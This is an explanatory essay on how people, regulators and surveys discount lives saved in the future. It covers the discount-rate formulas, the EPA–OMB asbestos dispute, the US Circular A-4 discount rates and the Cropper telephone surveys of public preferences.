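# Saving Lives Now or Later: How People, Regulators and Language Models Discount Future Lives

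## What it means to discount a life saved in the future

Discounting means giving a future cost or benefit less weight than the same cost or benefit today. Banks and businesses routinely discount money. Discounting is more contentious when the benefit is a life saved, meaning a premature death prevented, but the question is hard to avoid because many programmes save lives only after a delay. Removing asbestos from a building costs money this year and prevents cancers decades later. A safer store for nuclear waste may protect people who will live thousands of years from now. Both examples come from *Discounting and the Evaluation of Lifesaving Programs* (Cropper and Portney, 1990). Anyone who compares such a programme with one that saves lives immediately has to decide how much weight to give the later lives, even if they choose to weigh them equally. This applies to voters and government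 agencies, and to a language model (a computer program that learns to write from large amounts of text) when someone asks it for advice.

### One choice and the rate behind it

In *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994) asked households in Maryland which of two pollution-control programmes the government should choose. The programmes cost the same, and there was money for only one. Program A would save 100 lives now, and Program B would save 200 lives 25 years from now.

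The lives in such a question are statistical lives, meaning that nobody knows in advance whose they are. If a cleaner water supply lowers each of a million residents' chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, it will prevent about 100 deaths, but no resident can know that they were among those saved. Economists often put a money value on a statistical life. Krupnick (2001), in *How Much Will People Pay for Longevity*, describes that value as shorthand for willingness to pay divided by the reduction in risk. So if each resident would pay $500 for the cleaner water, a statistical life is valued at $5 million. The choice between Program A and Program B doesn't require a money value, because both programs are measured in lives.

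Suppose someone finds the two programmes exactly as good as each other. For that person 200 lives in 25 years is the indifference point for 100 lives now, and each later life has half the weight of a present one. That half is the discount factor: the number saved now, X, divided by the number saved later, Y. The discount rate turns it into a yearly figure, which makes it possible to compare answers about different delays. With T for the delay in years,

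discount rate = ln(Y/X) / T

where ln is the natural logarithm. Here it comes to ln 2 / 25, or about 2.8% a year. (Some economists compound once a year instead of continuously. For small rates this hardly matters. For larger ones it does: treating 120 units next year as equal to 100 today is a rate of 20% with annual compounding and 18.2% by the logarithm.)

Most people will not be exactly indifferent between the two programs, so a single choice gives only a bound on their discount rate. Someone who picks Program A gives 200 later lives less weight than 100 present ones, so their rate is above 2.8%, and could be 3% or 50%. Someone who picks Program B has a rate below 2.8%, which could be zero if they count every life the same, or negative if they would save fewer people later over more people now. To narrow the range, Cropper and colleagues asked a second question, with more later lives for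 those who had chosen A and fewer for those who had chosen B. Someone who picks A when B saves 200 lives, but picks B when it saves 400, has a rate between 2.8% and 5.5%.

This is the forced-choice method, in which the respondent picks between two answers and the numbers change each time until the indifference point is narrowed to a small range. A researcher can also ask for the indifference point directly (how many lives saved in 25 years would be as good as 100 saved now?). That gives an exact rate from one reply, but people find the question harder to answer.

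### Constant and falling rates

A rate of 2.8% over 25 years leaves open what happens over 5 years or 100. The simplest assumption is exponential discounting, which applies the same yearly rate whatever the delay. With r for that rate, a later life has the weight

e^(−rT)

and it takes e^(rT) later lives to match one life now. Economists know this form from the discounted-utility model, which Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, recount how quickly the profession took it up, both as a standard for public policy and as a description of how people behave. Samuelson had vouched for neither. He thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave that way.

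Under hyperbolic discounting the yearly rate falls as the delay grows. There are several formulas for it, and the common one gives a later life the weight

1 / (1 + kT)

so that it takes 1 + kT later lives to match one now. The constant k sets how steep the discount is. The table takes a person who is indifferent between 100 lives now and 200 in 25 years and extends that one answer both ways, with r = 2.8% and k = 0.04.

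| Delay | Later lives that match 100 now, exponential | Later lives that match 100 now, hyperbolic | Yearly rate behind the hyperbolic figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 115 | 120 | 3.6% |
| 25 years | 200 | 200 | 2.8% |
| 100 years | 1,600 | 500 | 1.6% |

The two are nearly impossible to tell apart over five years but differ more than threefold over a century, even though both started from the same answer to the same question. That is a good reason not to apply a rate measured at one delay to another.

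Postponing two programmes by the same number of years can also change which one a hyperbolic discounter prefers, but it never changes an exponential discounter's preference. For example, one programme might save 100 lives now and another 150 lives in 20 years. The hyperbolic discounter in the table prefers the first, because 150 lives saved in 20 years count only as much as 83 saved now. If both programmes are postponed by 50 years, the choice is between 100 lives in 50 years and 150 in 70. These count as much as 33 and 39 lives saved now, so the same person prefers the second programme. The exponential discounter prefers the first programme in both cases.

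Cropper and colleagues tried two other formulas for discounting lives at a falling rate. In one, the yearly rate falls linearly, which cannot continue forever because the rate eventually turns negative. In the other, the rate is inversely proportional to the delay, so the weight of a life shrinks by the same proportion between years 50 and 100 as between years 1 and 2.

### Why someone might prefer the earlier programme

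A researcher can calculate all these rates without knowing why anyone chose Program A, and there are at least five different reasons to choose it.

Pure time preference means giving later lives less weight only because they come later. Mogensen's *The only ethical argument for positive delta* defines its rate as the proportional rate at which the weight on utility (roughly, wellbeing) declines over time. A case in *Should Severity Assessments in Healthcare Priority Setting be Risk- and Time-Sensitive?* comes close to isolating this preference. One woman has a condition that is certain to kill her in a month. Another, 20 years younger, has a genetic condition that is certain to appear in 20 years and kill her a month after that. They will die at the same age, equally fast. The paper concludes that it is difficult to find any rational reason to think the first condition is worse.

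Uncertainty is a much more defensible reason to discount future lives. A programme that promises to save 200 lives in 25 years could lose its funding or fail to work. Someone who counts all lives equally but gives Program B a one in two chance of success expects it to save 100 people, and so will be indifferent between it and saving 100 people now. A researcher who assumed that the person expected all 200 to be saved would record a discount rate of 2.8%, even though the person does not discount lives at all. Survey writers can tell people to treat the later outcome as certain, but Frederick and colleagues doubt that people do accept this, or even can, since delay and uncertainty come together in ordinary life. They cite a study of money in which respondents were told that a "financially solid" institute was delaying a payment because it was "temporarily short of funds", an explanation that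 would probably make most respondents suspect some risk.

Uncertainty does not rise in fixed proportion to delay, though. The economist Tyler Cowen made this point in 2007 against colleagues who justify a discount for time by pointing to risk. He argued that beyond some horizon, the risk may not grow much as the delay lengthens. Suppose that Program B's one-in-two chance of failing falls entirely in its first five years, because a new government may cancel it. The measured annual rate is then 13.9% over 5 years, 2.8% over 25 and 0.7% over 100. This person would look like a steep hyperbolic discounter despite having no time preference. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time*, designed a task that covers both the uncertainty of the later lives and their distance in generations, which is one way to separate the two.

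Expected medical progress has a similar effect. If doctors in 25 years can cure the cancers that pollution causes, many of Program B's 200 people would live anyway, and the programme would save fewer than 200 lives. Some of the people who always chose the earlier programme told Cropper and colleagues that technology would make it cheaper to save lives later. The researchers were uneasy about this reply because they had wanted to learn people's preferences about lives separately from cost. They allowed that it might instead mean that future generations should take care of themselves, which would be a moral view rather than a forecast.

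A person may also feel closer to people alive now, much as they might care more about a neighbour than about a stranger abroad. The date then matters only because it is associated with whose lives are saved. Mogensen considers whether this partiality between generations could justify a positive discount rate.

Respondents may also choose Program A out of self-interest, because they or their children may be among the 100 people it saves. An 80-year-old is unlikely to be among the 200 saved later. If selfish motives drive the answers, older people should have higher discount rates than younger ones, which is partly why Cropper and colleagues looked at age.

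The formula combines all of these into one rate because its only inputs are X, Y and T. Suppose someone has no pure time preference but gives Program B an 80% chance of working, thinks better medicine would save a quarter of its beneficiaries anyway, and cares nine-tenths as much about people 25 years from now as about people today. Each later life then weighs 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.54 of a present one. This person would want about 185 later lives in exchange for 100 now, which gives a measured discount rate of 2.5% a year. Someone else could give the same answer purely because of time preference.

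The formula also treats saving 200 lives as worth exactly twice as much as saving 100. If a respondent thinks saving 200 people is less than twice as good, part of the measured discount comes from the size of the numbers rather than the delay. For instance, if the value of a rescue grew only with the square root of the number saved, the 2.8% discount rate would fall to 1.4%. Frederick and colleagues raise this problem for money, along with others such as inflation and the chance to invest. Those other problems matter much less for a question about lives, since nobody can invest a saved life.

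They also distinguish *time discounting*, which covers any reason for caring less about a future consequence, from *time preference*, which covers only a preference for having utility sooner. A choice between Program A and Program B measures time discounting, and we can't tell how much of it is time preference without ruling out the other reasons.

### The same person later, or a person not yet born

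In *Valuing future life and future lives*, Frederick (2006) builds a framework on two distinctions. The first is between discounting a future outcome because it will bring less utility and discounting the future utility itself. Someone who doubts that Program B will work expects less utility from it, whereas someone with a pure time preference gives the utility less weight because it comes later. The second distinction is between a person's own future utility and the utility of other people who will be alive in the future.

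That second distinction matters because an argument for discounting one's own future may not justify discounting other people's lives. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that the psychological connections within a life weaken over time. A person's distant future self is then in some ways like another person, and caring less about that self need not be irrational. Frederick and colleagues call this the most compelling argument for the logic of positive time preference, and Frederick had already examined it in his dissertation, *Discounting, Time Preference, and Identity* (2000). The argument might defend a smoker who neglects his own old age, but it doesn't justify favoring strangers today over strangers 25 years from now, because the chooser has no psychological connection to either group.

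Delayed lifesaving raises both issues, and writers on regulation have tended to conflate them. Revesz criticised this in *Environmental Regulation, Cost-Benefit Analysis, and the Discounting of Human Lives* (1999). Cropper and Portney had already separated the issues, distinguishing programmes that cut the risk of death immediately, those that cut it after a latency period, and those that cut it for people not yet born. A single programme, such as a safer waste store, can do all three.

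Latency is the time between a person's exposure to a hazard and their death from it. Cropper and Portney put it at 20 to 40 years for asbestos, so protecting a 40-year-old from exposure may not lower her risk of dying until she is 60. They say she should be willing to pay now what she would pay at 60 to reduce an immediate risk, discounted over the 20 years at the rate at which she trades present for future consumption. This is less than she would pay to reduce an immediate risk at 40. Her years between 40 and 60 were never in danger, so the protection saves less of her life, and she has to wait for the years it does save. In a worked example with a 5% rate, saving fewer years reduces the value to 70% of what she would pay to reduce an immediate risk at 40. Saving fewer years and having to wait for them together reduce it to 26%.

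They used this to correct both sides of a 1980s dispute over asbestos. The US Environmental Protection Agency had counted benefits at the full 100%, as if the risk came on the day of exposure. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews regulations, discounted for the 20-year delay but started from the value of a life at age 40 instead of 60. At a 5% rate, its method would give 38%.

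Economists can ask a person how she weighs the parts of her own life, but they cannot ask people who have not been born, so a planner has to decide for them. Cropper and Portney imagine a planner with no pure time preference, who gives the utility of every generation equal weight. They argue that even this planner will discount the money value of later lifesaving at the rate of return on capital, because money not spent on protecting future people can be invested to make them richer. The argument holds only if money can compensate people for risk, the funds have other uses, and investment pays a positive return. Someone must also deliver the compensation, and Cropper and Portney concede that the institutions to guarantee this may not exist. If the budget can only be spent on saving lives, the case for discounting fails, and the planner would count a life saved in the next century equally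 with one saved today, provided both had the same number of years left.

Program B is hard to place in this scheme because its wording leaves open whether the 200 people who would die in 25 years are adults today, not yet born, or some of each. With a delay of 100 years, almost all of them would be unborn today. Someone who gives different discount rates for the two delays may therefore treat time the same way in both cases but be thinking of different people.

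## Why regulators discount health benefits, and the objections

When a US agency proposes an expensive safety rule, it usually has to compare costs that firms will bear soon with deaths the rule will prevent much later. Almost everyone agrees that the agency should discount the costs. In 1985, asbestos regulation set off a public dispute about whether agencies should also discount the deaths.

### The asbestos dispute

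The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ban a chemical that posed an "unreasonable risk", and the agency made asbestos its test case. By the spring of 1984 it had drafted two rules that together would have ended nearly all uses of asbestos. A 1981 executive order from President Reagan required agencies to send major rules to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which could stop a rule if it concluded that the benefits did not outweigh the costs. A review was supposed to take 60 days, but OMB refused to release the asbestos rules and held up the EPA's work for nearly two years.

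The EPA had calculated that the ban would cost $0.83 million for each case of cancer avoided, but it had not put a money value on the lives. OMB wanted a full cost-benefit analysis, and when the EPA tried to produce one, the two agencies disagreed about discounting, among other things. Rothschild (2023), in *Unreasonable Risk*, reconstructs the argument from the EPA's archives. The EPA had discounted the costs but not the benefits. OMB called this inconsistent and suggested discounting the avoided cancers at 10% a year, arguing that investors used that rate most often. The EPA's career staff replied that this would depart from past practice and greatly shrink the projected benefits.

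The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) argued that asbestos cancers take 20 or 30 years to appear. At a discount rate of 10% a year, 100 deaths prevented in 20 years count as 15 prevented today, and 100 prevented in 30 years count as 6.

Using one of the monetary values placed on a life at the time, discounting determined whether an asbestos ban passed a cost-benefit test. According to ACUS's *Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life* (1988), an EPA official told a congressional hearing that $1 million per life served as a baseline for judging rules, and that it was "in essence an arbitrary figure". Nearly all asbestos cancers were fatal, so a ban costing $0.83 million per case passes without discounting. Discounting over 20 years at 10% cuts the $1 million to $149,000, less than a fifth of the ban's cost per case. Even at 3%, the value falls to $554,000 and the ban fails.

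The result depended just as much on whose deaths the EPA counted. Its total of 2,279 cancers covered only certain workers. Rothschild calculated that the agency's own risk estimate for city dwellers implied another 1,750 deaths. Including them would lower the cost to roughly $470,000 per case, and the ban would pass at a 3% discount rate but not at 10%.

Congress took up the matter in April 1985. One representative accused OMB of "ghoulishly insisting" on discounting the value of a human being, and a former congressman who had helped write the 1976 act said he could not tell whether the approach was more callous or more foolish. None of the EPA's main witnesses would defend it. The subcommittee later recommended that the agency refuse to discount over the latency period of a disease. But the EPA's head of research objected only that OMB had assumed latency periods that were far too long.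 The agency's head of planning supported discounting future health benefits, though he or she thought it much harder to justify across several generations.

Accounts differ on how central discounting was to the dispute. Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1991), in *Discounting Human Lives*, thought that the dispute "revolved in large part" around discounting. But OMB formally blocked the rules on the legal ground that the EPA had to leave asbestos to the workplace safety agency. Rothschild also found that the asbestos industry had lobbied OMB to take that position. Clifford Russell, an economist, helped run a workshop for the agencies in September 1985 and described it in Resources for the Future's *Discounting Human Life or the Anatomy of a Moral Economic Issue*. He recalled that discounting entered the asbestos debate late and became a convenient way to attack OMB. None of the officials at the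 workshop objected to discounting lives, although he noted that those who had opposed it on the record may not have been there.

The workshop's philosopher, Douglas MacLean, began from the premise that a life saved in 100 years is morally equivalent to one saved tomorrow. He considered six arguments for discounting and accepted only one, that money spent on saving lives has other uses. Paul Portney, an economist, suggested that an agency could leave the lives undiscounted and compound the costs forward to the year when it saves them, which politicians might find easier to accept. At 3%, spending $1 million today to save a life in 25 years would be reported as $2.09 million per life. This ranks programmes exactly as counting the later life as 48% of a life saved today would.

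The EPA proposed a new asbestos rule in January 1986, still without discounting lives. By the time it issued the final version in 1989, it had calculated the benefits both ways. Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit threw the rule out, mainly because the EPA had not properly examined milder measures than a ban. The judges also told the agency to discount benefits as well as costs, even benefits not measured in money, because discounting only the costs would skew the results and prevent an "apples-to-apples comparison". They cited an article in *The Economist* to support discounting non-monetary goods, and they judged the rule by the figures in which the EPA had discounted both costs and lives.

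The Fifth Circuit accepted the EPA's 3% discount rate because real interest rates had historically varied between 2% and 4%, but it rejected the EPA's choice to discount from the year a worker was exposed to asbestos rather than the year of injury. For a cancer that appears 30 years after exposure, correcting this at 3% would cut the benefit to 41% of what the EPA had claimed.

Another of the court's criticisms would have raised the estimated benefits. The EPA had counted only the lives saved over 13 years, up to 2000, and described any later ones as "unquantified". The judges pointed out that a 20-year-old starting work at the time would remain at risk for more than 30 years after that period. The agency's totals gave those later lives no weight, which is a harsher discount than any rate OMB had suggested. At 3%, a life saved in the fourteenth year would still have counted for 66% of a present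 one.

Sunstein and Rowell (2007), in *On Discounting Regulatory Benefits*, read the decision as suggesting that the law requires agencies to use the same rate for lives as for dollars. Other courts required less of agencies. In 1985, for example, a different appeals court rejected the Department of Energy's 10% rate because the department had not properly explained it.

### The postponement argument

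The judges said that discounting only the costs would distort a comparison, but did not work out how. Keeler and Cretin (1983) had already done so in *Discounting of Life-Saving and Other Nonmonetary Effects*.

Suppose that saving a life always costs $1 million and that unspent money grows at 3% a year. A planner with $1 million can save one life now, 2.09 lives after 25 years, 4.4 after 50 years or 19.2 after 100 years. A planner who gives all these lives equal weight should always wait longer, because a later date saves more lives, and so never saves anyone.

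The planner gets the same result using present values. Saving a life in 25 years costs $1 million then, which is $478,000 today after discounting at 3%. The benefit still counts as one whole life, so each year of delay increases the number of lives saved per dollar of present value.

More generally, let r be the return on money and d the rate at which the planner discounts lives. Waiting t years multiplies the value of the programme by

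((1 + r) / (1 + d))^t

If d is smaller than r, this grows without limit. If lives are discounted at the same rate as money, so that d equals r, it stays at 1 and the planner has no reason to prefer one date to another. Acting at once is better only if d is larger than r.

The argument also applies to the choice between saving 100 lives now (Program A) and 200 lives in 25 years (Program B). A planner who could invest Program A's budget at 3% and run the same programme 25 years later would save 209 people. That is nine more than Program B would save, with no discount applied to the lives themselves.

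Keeler and Cretin's result holds only if the ability to save lives does not diminish too quickly over time, as they openly state. If the cost of saving a life rises by 1% a year, waiting 25 years still saves 1.63 lives for every life that could be saved now. If it rises by 3% a year, waiting gains nothing. Environmental hazards often fail this condition. Revesz, the legal scholar who wanted separate treatment for latency and future generations, objected that a problem may become far more costly or even irreversible if a government leaves it alone. For example, money set aside this year to deal with asbestos later cannot protect the workers who breathe the fibres in the meantime.

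The economist Frank Ackerman and the lawyer Lisa Heinzerling replied that no government could politically get away with letting large numbers of people die while its fund grew. Sunstein and Rowell rightly found this beside the point, because nobody in the debate was recommending that governments wait. Keeler and Cretin wanted to show that a rule leads to an absurd result, and voters' refusal to follow the rule would not justify it.

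But the absurd result depends on several assumptions together, and a critic can give up a different one. The planner in the example has a fund that can be carried forward, which regulators rarely have. The cost of an asbestos ban falls on manufacturers and their customers. If the government delays the ban, they spend the savings or invest them for themselves rather than setting them aside to save lives in 2050. A planner who cannot move money between years can count all lives equally and still have no reason to postpone.

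*Differential discounting in the economic evaluation of healthcare programs* argues that the arguments for equal rates work only if the money value of health stays constant over time. If people grow richer and become willing to pay 1% more each year for the same protection, then discounting money at 3% and health at about 2% is consistent. This answers the charge of incoherence but doesn't remove the incentive to wait, because at those rates the planner still sees a fund that can be carried forward as gaining about 1% a year. The paper adds that whether unequal rates are sound depends mainly on whether the health budget is fixed and whether the decision maker wants to maximise health or welfare in general.

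Health economists still cite the paradox as a reason to use equal rates, though *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* notes that some of them think it has little practical significance. I think it is a good argument against using two different rates, but only when the spending can be postponed, and it gives no reason to think that a death in 25 years is less bad than a death today.

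Defenders of discounting have also warned that if future benefits count in full and the future is long, a government might have to keep the present generation poor for the sake of all the later ones. Sunstein and Rowell report both this argument and the seemingly opposite one that, without a discount, there would be too little lifesaving regulation. The two are more compatible than they seem, because in both a planner who gives the future full weight concludes that saving money is better than spending it, and the people alive now lose out.

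### Lives, dollars and people not yet born

Revesz accepted a discount for latent harms to people now living but rejected one for harms to future generations. In Sunstein and Rowell's account, he reasoned that people discount money because they can invest it and would rather consume sooner than later. Only the second reason applies to health. People can invest $100 at 3.5% and have about $200 in 20 years, while they cannot invest a year of life to get two later. But they may well mind a risk of cancer in 20 years less than the same risk now. Revesz saw no reason for the discount on latent harms to equal the market return on money. Moore and Viscusi had estimated people's real discount rate for their own future health at about 2%. At that rate, preventing a death after a 20-year latency period counts 67% as much as preventing one now, compared with 26% at 7%.

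People's impatience about their own lives gives no such reason to discount the lives of others. Revesz found no good reason why the death of a ten-year-old in 2040 should count for less than the death of a ten-year-old today. But he accepted that the present generation need not spend more than necessary to achieve a given result.

Ackerman and Heinzerling opposed the practice more broadly, calling it "a fancy justification for foisting our problems off" onto later people. Their best-known example is that, at 5%, the deaths of a billion people in 500 years matter less than one death today. This is correct, and even understated, since it would take about 39 billion deaths in 500 years to equal one today. But the example is shocking largely because it holds the rate constant for five centuries. Under the hyperbolic formula with k = 0.04, the same billion deaths would be equivalent to 48 million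 deaths today.

Cowen and Parfit went further in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), denying that the date of a harm has any moral importance of its own. A genetic deformity in 20 years' time, they argued, is no less bad than one today. The reasons people give for discounting may be real, but they correlate only imperfectly with time. For example, delaying a benefit that people will consume rather than invest may have no opportunity cost, so opportunity cost would not justify discounting it each year. Some people argue that democratic governments should discount because voters do, but Cowen and Parfit replied that this "provides no answer" when the people affected have no vote. On their view, an agency should adjust for each of these reasons where it applies, rather than discount by date.

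Sunstein and Rowell thought that both camps had misdescribed what agencies do. Agencies value a reduction in risk by what people will pay for it. Suppose a rule will remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death 25 years from now, and people will then pay $600 each for it. At a 3% discount rate, an agency counts this as $287 per person today. In Sunstein and Rowell's view, the agency has discounted the money rather than anyone's life. If the agency instead asks people what they would pay now to avoid a cancer in 25 years, their answers already include their own discount, so the agency should not apply another.

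To keep their argument for discounting simple, Sunstein and Rowell imagine a Last Generation with no successors. The argument works well for that generation if one accepts willingness to pay as the measure of value. It does not apply to the choice between Program A and Program B, where the lives are not given a monetary value, and no one can ask unborn people what they would pay. Sunstein and Rowell accept that cost-benefit analysis with discounting can lead the present generation to treat later ones unjustly. But they deny that a discount rate of zero would fix this, because it could direct money to projects that leave later generations worse off than ordinary investment would. Their remedy is to work out separately what the present generation owes later ones.

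In *Rational Discounting for Regulatory Analysis*, Viscusi (2007) wanted agencies to count effects on later generations in full and then discount them by the same method as near ones. At a 3% discount rate, an effect has a weight of 0.55 after 20 years, 0.23 after 50 and 0.05 after 100. He also asked why the present generation should count its descendants at all, given that they will probably be richer. He saw signs of self-interest in European survey data that he had analysed with Joni Hersch, in which people under 35 were willing to pay 2.8% more for petrol to protect the climate, while those aged 65 and over would pay only 1.0% more.

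It probably is, but it shows how people are likely to vote rather than what they owe anyone. The point about wealth is also weaker for lives than for money. A richer person gains less from an extra $1,000, but there is no reason to think she loses less by dying. Her life is worth more on the willingness-to-pay measure that Viscusi himself uses.

In response to Revesz, OMB conceded that lives saved today cannot be invested, but argued that the resources that would have saved them can be, and could save more lives later. This is the postponement argument again, and it has the same weakness. Sunstein and Rowell note that nobody knows whether the savings will be invested for future generations or consumed.

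### The official rates

OMB suggested a discount rate of 10% in the 1980s and 7% from 1992, but agencies did not always follow it. The EPA alone used 10% for a rule on locomotive emissions, 7% for drinking water and 3% for lead paint.

In September 2003 OMB issued Circular A-4, which told agencies to present their analyses of regulations using discount rates of both 7% and 3%. John Graham, who ran OMB's regulatory review office at the time, explains the reasoning in *Valuing the Future* (2007). The 7% rate represents the average pre-tax return on private investment, and is appropriate if a rule's costs displace investment. The 3% rate represents how consumers trade present for future consumption, measured by after-tax returns on savings, and is appropriate if the costs reach consumers through higher prices. Analysts often cannot tell which effect a rule will have, so OMB asked for both rates.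 It also required agencies to discount benefits at the same rate as costs, and Graham cites Keeler and Cretin on the absurd results of using different rates.

For effects on later generations, the circular kept both rates but let agencies also show results at a lower positive rate. Graham mentions surveys in which both the public and economists gave lower rates for longer delays. Viscusi thought the 2003 rates were more reasonable than the earlier ones, but he criticised the open-ended allowance for lower rates.

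In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced the two rates with a single rate of 2%. In January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, which directed OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 version. The table shows how each rate discounts 100 lives, assuming annual compounding and a constant rate.

| Yearly rate | Source | 100 lives saved in 25 years count as | 100 lives saved in 100 years count as |
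|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Circular A-4, 2023 | 61 | 14 |
| 3% | Circular A-4, 2003 | 48 | 5 |
| 7% | Circular A-4, 2003 | 18 | 0.1 |
| 10% | OMB on asbestos, 1980s | 9 | 0.007 |

Raising the discount rate from 2% to 3% reverses the choice between the two programmes. Program B's 200 later lives count as 122 at 2%, which is more than the 100 that Program A saves now. They count as 96 at 3% and 37 at 7%.

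The EPA has since applied the change to its instructions for COBRA, a program for estimating the health and economic benefits of cleaner air. The instructions were revised on September 30, 2025 to call for rates of 3% and 7%, according to *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, by EDGI, a group that tracks changes to federal websites. EDGI found that the software still had a default of 2%, so users had to type in the new rates by hand. It also objected that the administration had sought no peer review or public comment on the return to the 2003 circular, whereas the 2023 revision had gone through both.

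Instructions for one tool do not determine whether the EPA will put a money value on deaths from air pollution when it writes its own rules. That decision comes before the choice of discount rate, because if an agency leaves avoided deaths out of its monetised total, as the EPA did with asbestos, discounting them at 2% or 7% makes no difference to the total.

The Department of Health and Human Services does put a value on them. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a central estimate of $14.1 million per statistical life, with a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million. The department's analysts use the 3% and 7% rates, but they also raise the value of a statistical life by 1.117% a year, in line with expected growth in real earnings, which offsets part of the discount. By 2051 the central value would be about $18.6 million, which is worth $8.9 million today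 at 3% and $3.4 million at 7%. Relative to today's value of $14.1 million, 100 lives saved in 25 years then count as 63 or 24 lives saved today, instead of the 48 or 18 in the table.

The department's value for a single year of life rises with the discount rate. Kearsley divides the $14.1 million by the discounted number of years that a 40-year-old has left. That number is 23.1 at 3% and 13.7 at 7%, so a year of life is worth $611,000 at 3% and $1,030,000 at 7%. Switching from 3% to 7% therefore increases the present value of a year of life gained within about the next 14 years, and reduces the value of years gained later.

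The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the British Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, used a discount rate of 3.5% for most costs and benefits but 1.5% for health effects. At 3.5%, 100 lives saved 25 years from now count as 42 saved today, and at 1.5% they count as 69. British health economists have often applied 3.5% to both costs and health effects. *Assessing the cost-effectiveness of HPV vaccination strategies for adolescent girls and boys in the UK* did so, but also tested 1.5% for health effects because the virus can cause cancer many years after infection. The study also cites guidance from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatments, that its committees may consider 1.5% for both costs and benefits in some cases.

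Dutch guidelines discount costs at 4% and health at 1.5%, according to *Contributions of decision science to ethical priority-setting in climate and health research*. Using those two rates together amounts to assuming that health becomes about 2.5% more valuable relative to money every year, more than twice the growth the US health department expects.

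## Surveys that found steep discounting of future lives

While manufacturers were challenging the asbestos ban in court, Cropper and colleagues began asking the public how much a life saved later should count. They reported their first results in 1991, published a four-page paper, *Rates of Time Preference for Saving Lives*, in 1992, and gave a full account in 1994. Their median respondent thought saving six people 25 years from now was as good as saving one now. At the 3% rate the EPA had used for asbestos, saving about two people 25 years from now would be equivalent to saving one now.

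### Three telephone surveys

The first survey, in November and December 1990, reached about 1,000 households in Maryland. Interviewers asked people to choose between Program A, which would save 100 lives now, and Program B, which would save 200 lives later. "Later" meant 25 years for half of the households and 100 years for the other half. A follow-up question used a new, randomly chosen number of later lives.

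In March and April 1991 the researchers asked 564 households in and around Washington, D.C., a revised version of the question. Program B now had a delay of 50 years, and the number of lives it would save started at one of ten values. The follow-up question changed the delay instead of the number, to 25 years for people who had chosen Program A and to 100 years for people who had chosen Program B.

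The last survey, in the autumn of 1991, covered 1,000 households across the United States and used delays of five and ten years. It also included questions about money and about saving people of different ages. Over 3,000 households took part in the whole project, but some of those around Washington answered only the question about age. About 2,600 chose between saving lives at different dates, according to a summary Cropper and Portney wrote for the magazine of Resources for the Future, a research institute where both held posts.

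The researchers deliberately gave almost no information about either programme in the question. In written trials they had described real policies, such as burning hazardous waste or burying it. Many people disliked incineration so much that the numbers hardly mattered to them, and the programme with later benefits won no more support when it saved more lives. Without those details, people paid attention to the numbers and dates, though they could also imagine details of their own.

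The wording of the Maryland questions may have made Program A look better. The opening question stated that 200 people would die at the later date unless there was a programme. The follow-up could then offer to save thousands of people at that date, but the published wording doesn't change the number who would die. Anyone who remembered the 200 had reason to doubt the offer.

### From choices to rates

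Two answers only place a person's discount rate within a range, so Cropper and colleagues estimated the distribution of rates across the sample. They varied the numbers between households and recorded the share that chose Program A each time. Someone who chooses Program A has a discount factor below X/Y, so the share choosing it equals the share whose discount factor is below that ratio.

Asked to choose between saving 100 lives now (Program A) and 200 lives in 25 years (Program B), 68% of respondents chose Program A, so their annual discount rates were above 2.8%. When Program B saved 500 lives, 51% still chose Program A, so their rates were above 6.4%. The share choosing Program A falls to 50% when Program B saves about 640 lives, the median indifference point.

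The 51% combines answers to both questions. People who chose Program B when it saved 200 lives would presumably also choose it when it saved 500, so only the other 68% needed to be asked about the higher number. If three-quarters of them still chose Program A, the share of the whole sample is 0.68 × 0.75 = 0.51.

| Delay | Survey | Median yearly rate | Later lives equal to one now | Weight of one later life |
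|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | National | 16.8% | 2.3 | 0.43 |
| 10 years | National | 11.2% | 3.1 | 0.33 |
| 25 years | Maryland | 7.4% | 6.4 | 0.16 |
| 50 years | Washington | 4.8% | 11 | 0.09 |
| 100 years | Maryland | 3.8% | 44 | 0.02 |

The 1994 paper gives slightly inconsistent figures for the longest delay. Cropper and colleagues report a median of 45 lives in the abstract and 44 in the text, and a median discount rate of 3.4% in one place, 3.7% in another and 3.8% in a table. A median of 44 lives implies a rate of 3.8%. A rate of 3.4% would correspond to only 30 lives, and is the same as their estimate of the mean rate at 100 years.

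Either way, the discount rate falls steeply as the delay grows. Someone who discounted at a constant 16.8% a year would value saving one life now as much as saving 67 lives in 25 years, or almost 20 million in a century.

Most of the fall in the discount rate comes from a large discount in the first few years. A life saved five years from now counts less than half as much as one saved today. Lengthening the delay from five years to ten raises the number of lives required by only 5.6% a year, and lengthening it from 25 years to 100 raises it by about 2.6% a year. Each of these comparisons uses two halves of the same survey, so unlike comparisons between surveys, they don't depend on whether people in Maryland resemble people in the rest of the country.

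The median number of lives required rises by a factor of 11 over the first 50 years and by a factor of only 4 over the next 50, which suggests that people see the first 50 years as longer. Cropper and Portney said the opposite when they explained the falling rate in their magazine article for Resources for the Future.

The median discount rate for 25 years is close to the official 7% rate in the 2003 circular, and the median for 100 years is nearer to the circular's 3% rate. An agency that wanted to discount lives as the median respondent did would need different rates for different delays.

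### Which formula fits

Cropper and colleagues tested formulas in which the yearly rate falls with time. If it falls in a straight line, starting at a and dropping by b each year, the number of later lives equal to one now is

e^(aT − bT²/2)

No single line fitted all the delays. The answers for 5 and 10 years gave a discount rate that falls from 34% to zero in less than 12 years, while the answers for 25 and 100 years gave a rate that falls from 8.7% to zero in 122 years.

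Their other formula makes the yearly rate inversely proportional to the time elapsed, T. The number of later lives is then T^g. They estimated g at about 0.8, which implies a rate of 80% in year 1 and 0.8% in year 100. (The paper's text gives 0.08 for year 100, which seems to be an error for 0.008.) They had rejected this formula in 1991, when they had data only for delays of 25 years or more.

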